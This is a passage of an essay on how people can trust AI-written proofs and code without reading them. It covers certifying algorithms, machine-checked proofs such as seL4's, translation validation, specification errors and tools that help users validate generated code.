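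For other purposes, people need the ideas inside the proof. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) expects that mathematicians would find all sorts of new uses for the ideas in the 372 results, if and when they understood them. He allows that people could also leave the understanding to AI models. In CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* (2026), a mathematician with 45 years' experience argues that the work consists of understanding why a proof works and extending it to new settings. Programmers likewise need to understand how a function works when they have to modify it instead of just calling it.

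### Whether a clearer proof exists

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, asks whether an equivalent but clearer proof might exist for some of these results. Letovsky, who wrote a thesis on program understanding in the 1980s, suggests measuring a proof's length relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Anything in the library adds nothing to the length, because readers already know it or can look it up. Naming an argument that a proof uses repeatedly also shortens the proof. For example, a 40-line argument that appears ten times takes up 400 lines, but stating it once and citing it ten times takes about 50.

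An AI model that never introduces such a definition adds accidental length to its proof, as the agents in SlopCodeBench did to their programs. But a short proof isn't always easier to read, because the reader may not know everything in the library it uses. The two solutions Sauer recognised may be short given a library that contains his technique, but a mathematician who doesn't know the technique has to read that background as well.

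The largest recent proof would have to be far shorter for one person to review it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed to have proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. CNA gives the length as roughly 250,000 pages. At an assumed ten pages an hour, one person would need more than 12 years of full-time work to read it, and over a year to read a version a tenth as long. Researchers had verified the solution within days, according to a newspaper report that 72news.ru cites, but it doesn't say how, and one person couldn't have read every page in that time.

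Even so, much of the proof may be familiar to mathematicians. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London told the *Financial Times* that it was in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it relies on structures that people had built. If she is right, the part of the library that is new to experts could be far shorter than 250,000 pages, though nobody has yet published an estimate.

### Why the published cases can mislead

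Most published cases are ones that somebody could verify. AlphaDev, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can only return solutions that an automatic check can score. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. OpenAI is also withholding a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. If a correct solution never convinces anyone, outsiders can't tell it from a failed attempt. The cases that would best support the view that opacity is inherent are therefore the least likely to be published.

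Famous results also attract people who want to explain them. Suppose 100 correct solutions are hard to read, 20 of them are famous, and people have explained 15 of the famous ones and none of the others. Someone who knows only the famous cases will conclude that 75% of hard-to-read solutions can be explained, but people have explained only 15% of all 100. The other 85 may be impossible to explain briefly, or nobody may have tried.

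The evidence is also biased in the other direction. An expert's remark that a paper belongs in the bin spreads further than a report that another paper was clear, so unreadable work may be less common than it appears.

A random sample would avoid most of these problems. Researchers could draw results from OpenAI's release that have a complete formal proof, and give experts in the right field a fixed number of hours to explain each one. Other mathematicians could then try to judge each proof from the explanation alone, with some deliberately flawed proofs mixed in. The share they judged correctly at each level of difficulty would be better evidence of whether hard results can be made reviewable than any number of famous examples.

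## Checking correctness without reading the code

People can trust an answer without understanding how a program found it if they can check the answer itself. The equations that confirm AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication scheme are one such check, and many ordinary programs could come with one. A reviewer then reads the check instead of the program, so the program's clutter no longer matters.

### A certificate for two tables

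Suppose some wedding guests refuse to share a table, and a program has to work out whether two tables are enough. The guests form a graph, with a line between each pair who won't sit together. Two tables are enough if the graph is two-colourable, meaning that each guest can be coloured red or green so that no line joins two guests of the same colour. If the program answers only "yes" or "no", the user can't tell from the answer whether it is right.

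A certifying program also returns a certificate, which is extra output that lets a simple program confirm this particular answer. If the answer is yes, the certificate is the colouring. If the answer is no, it is an odd cycle, meaning a closed loop of an odd number of guests in which each refuses to sit with the next. If Ann won't sit with Ben, Ben won't sit with Cal and Cal won't sit with Ann, the colours have to alternate around the loop, and Ann would need to be both red and green. This function checks both kinds of certificate, given the set of feuding pairs:

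```python
def check(feuds, two_tables_enough, certificate):
    if two_tables_enough:      # a colour for each guest
        return all({certificate[a], certificate[b]} == {"red", "green"}
                   for a, b in feuds)
    n = len(certificate)       # the guests around the loop, in order
    return n % 2 == 1 and all(
        (certificate[i - 1], certificate[i]) in feuds or
        (certificate[i], certificate[i - 1]) in feuds
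        for i in range(n))
```

To find a certificate, the program colours one guest red, everyone that guest is feuding with green, their other enemies red, and so on, recording who gave each guest a colour. It starts again for any guests it hasn't reached. If a line joins two guests of the same colour, the program traces both back to the guest it started from. Together the two trails have an even number of lines, so adding the line that joins the two guests makes an odd loop.

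To establish soundness, a user who checks the certificate only needs to know that a graph with an odd cycle can't be two-coloured. The converse, that every graph that isn't two-colourable contains an odd cycle, takes some work to prove. The program's author needs it to be sure of completeness, meaning that the program can always produce a certificate.

### How far certificates reach

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) traces the approach to a bug in LEDA, a library of graph algorithms. From 1991, LEDA included a test of whether a graph is planar, meaning that it can be drawn without any lines crossing. In 1993 a researcher sent LEDA's makers a planar drawing of a graph that the program had classified as non-planar. The algorithm was well known to be correct, but the implementation had a mistake, which took them some days to find. They then decided that a program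 should justify its answers in a way the user can easily check.

LEDA's checkers are much shorter than the programs they check. The program that finds the largest possible set of non-overlapping pairs in a graph has 280 lines, and its checker has 26. The planarity program has 900 lines, and its checker has 130. If review time depended only on length, reading the checker instead of the program would be about eleven times as fast in the first case and seven times as fast in the second. The actual saving is a little smaller, because the reviewer also has to learn why the certificate proves the answer.

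McConnell and colleagues require that the certificate be easy to check and that there be a simple reason why it shows the answer is correct. A complete record of the program's run would be easy to check step by step, but the user would still have to work out why those steps lead to the right answer. A checker that tested the answer directly against the specification would need no explanation, but for some problems that is as hard as solving them from scratch.

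McConnell and colleagues also prove that any program that accepts every input, and that someone has formally proved correct, has a certifying version that is slower by at most a constant factor. Its certificate consists of the program's text, the proof and a record of the run. They admit that this isn't a practical method, because people mostly want certificates when they have no proof.

The result can fail when a program may assume something about its input. For example, it is easy to write a program that runs any other program it receives and returns the output, assuming the other program eventually stops. A certifying version would also have to stop when that assumption is false, which would require solving the halting problem.

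Producing a certificate can make a program slower. For two-colouring the extra time is negligible, but for planarity the program takes between two and ten times as long. In 2010, the fastest known certifying test of whether a graph stays connected after losing any two points took time proportional to the square of the graph's size, while ordinary tests took time proportional to the size itself. Researchers later found a certifying test whose time is also proportional to the size, so that slowdown had been accidental.

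### Checking a program with its own answers

Some programs can be checked even if they return no certificate. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) develops a theory of checkers that run the program again on other inputs and compare the results. The checker almost certainly accepts an answer if the program is right on every input, and almost certainly rejects a wrong answer. If the answer is right but the program is wrong on some other input, the checker may accept or reject it.

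One of their examples is a program that decides whether two graphs, G and H, are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose it says they are different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose G or H, shuffles the names in the chosen graph, and asks the program whether the result is the same as G. If G and H do differ, a correct program will always answer correctly. But if they are the same, the shuffled graph gives no clue about which one the checker chose, so the program contradicts its original answer half the time. After 20 rounds, the chance that a wrong answer goes undetected is about one in a million.

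Blum and Kannan allowed the checker to be complicated and assumed that it was correct. McConnell's demand for a simple checker is more useful to a human reviewer, who has to read the checker.

Both methods check one answer at a time. That is often enough for a program that plans a route or sorts a list, because the user can run a slower program if the checker rejects an answer. It isn't enough for software that has to keep working, such as the software in a pacemaker or the core of an operating system, because a rejection comes too late and there may be no backup to take over.

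### Proofs that cover every input

A machine-checked proof covers all the inputs in advance. For the bit trick that tests for powers of two, the statement to prove might look like this in Lean:

```lean
theorem correct (n : Nat) :
    isPowerOfTwo n = true ↔ ∃ k, n = 2 ^ k
```

This statement means that for every natural number *n*, the function returns true exactly when *n* is 2 to the power of some natural number *k*. A reviewer has to read it and check that the proof relies on no unproved assumptions. This work is the same whether the proof is 10 lines or 10,000, and whether the function is the bit trick or the cluttered loop, because Lean's small core program checks every step of the proof.

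Besides that core program, the reviewer still trusts that the statement describes what the users want and that Lean's account of how the function behaves matches what happens when the function runs. This match depends on the compiler, the machine and any unproved code the function calls.

Proof-carrying code, which George Necula and Peter Lee developed in the 1990s, uses such proofs between parties who don't trust each other. The person receiving a program publishes a safety policy, such as "read only from this block of memory and write only to that one". The author sends the program with a proof that it follows the policy. The recipient's computer works out from the program what must be true for it to be safe, then checks that the proof establishes this. Finding the proof may be hard, but the recipient doesn't have to do it.

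If someone tampers with the program in transit, either the proof no longer matches it or the altered program is still safe. But safety is a much weaker property than correctness. A filter meant to pick out certain network messages can satisfy the memory policy even if it discards them all.

### What seL4's proof left to read

The best-known proof about a large existing program is about seL4, a kernel, which is the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps other programs from interfering with each other. In 2009, seL4's developers proved that the kernel's C code can do only what an abstract specification allows. If the proof's assumptions hold, this means, among other things, that the kernel can't crash or enter an infinite loop.

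Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics* gives the size of the proof as 200,000 lines, or about 3,500 printed pages. The proof covered 7,500 of the kernel's 8,700 lines of C, so there were about 27 lines of proof for each verified line, or about 22 without the general tools and libraries. A program checked the proof, so nobody has to read it to trust the result.

The specification has 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code. This comparison understates how much shorter the specification is, because C is a compact notation for this purpose. Written in the notation of the proof, the C code takes about 15,000 lines, three times as many as the specification. The specification also uses simpler concepts. Still, a threefold reduction is far less than LEDA's checkers achieve, and it suggests that much of a kernel's complexity is essential.

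The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on work specific to seL4, while designing and writing the kernel took 2.2. The developers thought they could repeat the proof for a new kernel in about six person-years. Verifying seL4 seems to have slowed it only slightly. Passing a message from one program to another took 224 processor cycles, compared with 206 for a similar kernel with a hand-tuned assembly routine, though the proof didn't yet cover seL4's fast path.

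Proofs also have to change with the code. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014) report that the team had kept the proof up to date for almost a decade as the kernel changed. By 2015, the proof files had grown to around 500,000 lines, partly because they covered more features and properties.

### Models that write the proof as well

If an AI model can write the proof, verification could require far less of the human work that made seL4 exceptional. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) tests this with a set of 12,504 formal specifications. Given a specification, the model has to write a program and whatever proof the verification tool needs. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus leave much of the proof to an automatic solver, whereas a Lean proof usually has to spell out more of the steps. The tasks also differ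 between the three languages, so the success rates aren't exactly comparable.

*VERINA* (2025) tests whether a model can write the program, the specification and the proof for each of 189 short programming tasks in Lean. With one attempt per task, the best model in the original tests, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote correct programs for 61.4% of the tasks and sound and complete specifications for 51.0%, but only 3.6% of its proofs succeeded.

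The proof figure is certainly out of date. On an older Dafny benchmark, in which models fill in missing proof hints in existing programs, the best score rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. OpenAI's unreleased model has since supplied Lean proofs for many of its research results. Proof-writing improves quickly because a checker can reward correct proofs automatically, as in *Propose, Solve, Verify*. No comparable checker exists for the specification, because only people can say what they wanted.

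### A plain version to read and a fast version to run

Sometimes the specification can be a program. A team could treat the clean loop for powers of two as the specification but run the bit trick. Reviewers would read only the loop, as long as a tool proved that the two functions always return the same result.

This is translation validation, which Amir Pnueli and colleagues proposed in 1998 as an alternative to proving a whole compiler correct. The tool checks each translation separately, so the compiler can be arbitrarily complicated. In the example, a tool would use a logic solver to search for an unsigned 64-bit number for which the functions give different answers. The clean loop needs at most 63 halvings, so the tool can write it out as 63 conditional steps and treat each bit of the input as an unknown. If the solver shows that no such number exists, the functions are equivalent. Testing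 every input instead would take about 585 years at a billion per second.

Translation validation works on real compilers. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein used it to show that seL4's compiled code behaves like its C code, which removed the need to trust the compiler. Alive2 (2021) checks individual changes that LLVM, a widely used compiler framework, makes to a program. Running it on LLVM's own tests led to reports of 47 new bugs.

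The same approach suits code that a language model has optimised. *The New Compiler Stack* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews 159 studies of language models in compilation and concludes that any system that lets a model change code directly needs a separate validation step. In the more cautious designs it describes, the model only chooses from transformations that people have defined. Those choices are safe, but the model can't discover new kinds of optimisation.

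By Rice's theorem, no tool can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, and practical tools often return no answer on complicated loops or check them only up to a fixed number of repetitions. Fast GPU kernels often add numbers in a different order from the plain version, which changes the rounding, so the outputs aren't identical even when the kernel is good enough. Someone has to specify how much difference is acceptable.

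When the tools succeed, readable code can be fast. For encryption, Google's Chrome browser uses arithmetic routines that a tool generated from short, general descriptions, with machine-checked proofs. The routines run about as fast as the best hand-written C code.

### Specifications that were wrong

A proof checker accepts a proof of the wrong statement if the proof is valid. If the specification of a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. As McConnell and colleagues point out, the check also has to confirm that the output contains the same items as the input. The specification of a compression program might require that decompressing a compressed file give back the original, but a program that leaves every file unchanged satisfies that too.

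Professionals also make mistakes when they write specifications. seL4's developers found 144 bugs in the C code during verification, after testing and student projects had found 16. They also found about 150 in the specification, according to NICTA (2009), the research centre where they worked. Trying to prove that code matches a specification exposes errors in either one, because the proof fails where they disagree, but it doesn't expose errors that they share.

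Specifications can also misdescribe the world around a program. Yang and colleagues (2011) tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, for about six years of processor time and found no wrong translations in the latest version at the time. This is very good evidence that such proofs work. But they had found two bugs in an earlier version, because its description of the target machine's instructions left out a limit on the size of a number.

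Arithmetic caused a similar error in Java's standard library. Joshua Bloch reported in 2006 that its binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, could fail on lists of more than about a billion items. The method came from a textbook that proved it correct. The proof assumed that adding two whole numbers always gives their sum, but in Java a sum that is too large becomes negative.

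Fonseca and colleagues (2017) found 16 bugs in three distributed systems (systems that run across several computers) whose developers had proved them correct. The bugs came from wrong specifications, faulty verification tools and, most often, false assumptions about the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk. None was in the protocols that the proofs covered.

A specification can be correct and still omit something important. Researchers had proved that the procedure Wi-Fi devices use to agree on an encryption key kept the key secret. In 2017, Vanhoef and Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device install the same key twice, which weakened the encryption without revealing the key. The proofs were valid, but they didn't model when a device installs its key.

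Most specifications describe only the relation between input and output. They leave out memory use, running time and whether the running time leaks a secret. For example, a password check can leak the password if it takes longer when more of the first letters are right. Specifications also don't usually require that the next programmer be able to change the code. A proof can show that a modification behaves correctly, but not that it fits the program in Naur's sense.

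If models write the specifications too, people have to check those. The best model tested on VERINA got only about half of its specifications right. Unit tests are partial specifications by example, and they have the same weakness. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (Gureja, Tommasone et al., 2025) reports that a human examination of model-written tests found substantial blind spots. Requiring solutions to pass more of these tests also removed a disproportionate share of the harder problems from a set of training data. Adding flawed checks can therefore make a verifier reject more correct solutions, especially to hard problems, while still accepting some wrong ones.

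### Asking people about a description of the code

Many users can't read a formal specification, and most requests to a coding model don't come with one. *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives people an English description to check instead. "Literate programming" is Donald Knuth's term from the 1980s for writing programs mainly for people to read.

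A language model's summary of the code might leave out the detail that is wrong. So the system uses fixed rules to translate most of the code into a description that keeps every condition, loop and calculation. A model supplies only short phrases for calls to outside libraries, such as "create a table". It also compares the description with the user's original request and highlights places where they may disagree.

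For each highlighted place, the user answers a question about what the program should do, and the system repairs the code to match. For a complicated algorithm, the description can state properties instead of steps, such as that the output list is in order and has the same elements as the input. A tool then searches for inputs on which the code violates the properties the user approved. The search has limits, so it can find errors but doesn't prove there are none.

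Yuan and colleagues first examined about 400 bugs in Python code by Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Two experienced programmers judged that 82 to 83% of them were visible in the English description. Nearly half of the visible bugs arose because the user hadn't specified something and the model made a plausible choice that the user didn't want. For example, the code might drop records that the user expected to keep. Even clear code wouldn't show whether that choice was right. The 17 to 18% of bugs that weren't visible in the description mostly involved details of Python or its libraries.

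The main study had only eight participants, four professional programmers and four people with little programming experience. They worked on eight tasks that GPT-5.4 had initially got wrong. For each task they used either the new system or one of three others, and nobody saw the same task twice, so each system had 16 attempts. The participants rated the new system highest for finding problems, understanding the code and confidence in using it. It slowed them down on short tasks, but on longer ones it gave about the best combination of correctness and time.

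The main results come from a simulation in which a language model that could see a correct solution played the user. Across two models and two sets of tasks, the share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%. Real users, however, often don't know exactly what they want until someone asks. Yuan and colleagues found that the simulated answers were almost as similar to real participants' answers as the participants' answers were to one another, which is reassuring, but the comparison covers only a few tasks.

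Most of the benefit seems to come from directing people to the right place. Without the links between the request and the description, GPT-5.4's success rate on one set of hard tasks fell from 91.9% to 72.3%. People still have a lot to decide. On complex finance programs, the system with GPT-5.4 asked an average of 86 questions per program, about one for every four lines of code, and 55% of them led to a change. Some of those questions may have been unnecessary, but if a user skips them, the model has to guess.

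### When the specification is shorter than the code

Checking code without reading it saves the most work when a short specification describes a long or difficult program. Examples include sorting, searching, route-finding, compression, encryption and any fast routine that has a simple equivalent. The most extreme cases are in mathematics. The generalised Riemann hypothesis takes a few lines to state, plus its definitions, but the claimed proof is far too long for one person to review. If a machine checked a formal version of the proof, people could trust the result even if nobody ever found a clearer proof. So when a problem has a short specification, people may be able to confirm that a solution is correct even if every possible solution is hard to understand.

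Compilers and databases fall in between. Their specifications are long, but many programs depend on the same one, so the effort of reading it is shared. A kernel like seL4 is a harder case because its specification is long and mostly specific to that kernel.

Payroll and tax software gains much less. Its rules are an example of what Brooks called conformity, and a complete specification has to include every exemption, threshold and date, so it may be nearly as long as well-written code. Proving that the code matches the specification still catches errors, but somebody has to check the specification against the law, and clear code might be just as easy to check.

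Other software has no exact specification. A team can specify that a spam filter never deletes a message, but it can't specify exactly which messages are spam or what makes a screen easy to use. People can test such software and watch how it performs, but they need readable code to judge how it will handle cases they haven't tried, as with Google's scheduling rule.

Many applications contain all of these kinds of code. A payroll system might sort records, encrypt them, apply tax rules and lay out a payslip. Its developers could rely on proofs for the sorting and encryption and spend their review time on the tax rules and the payslip layout.
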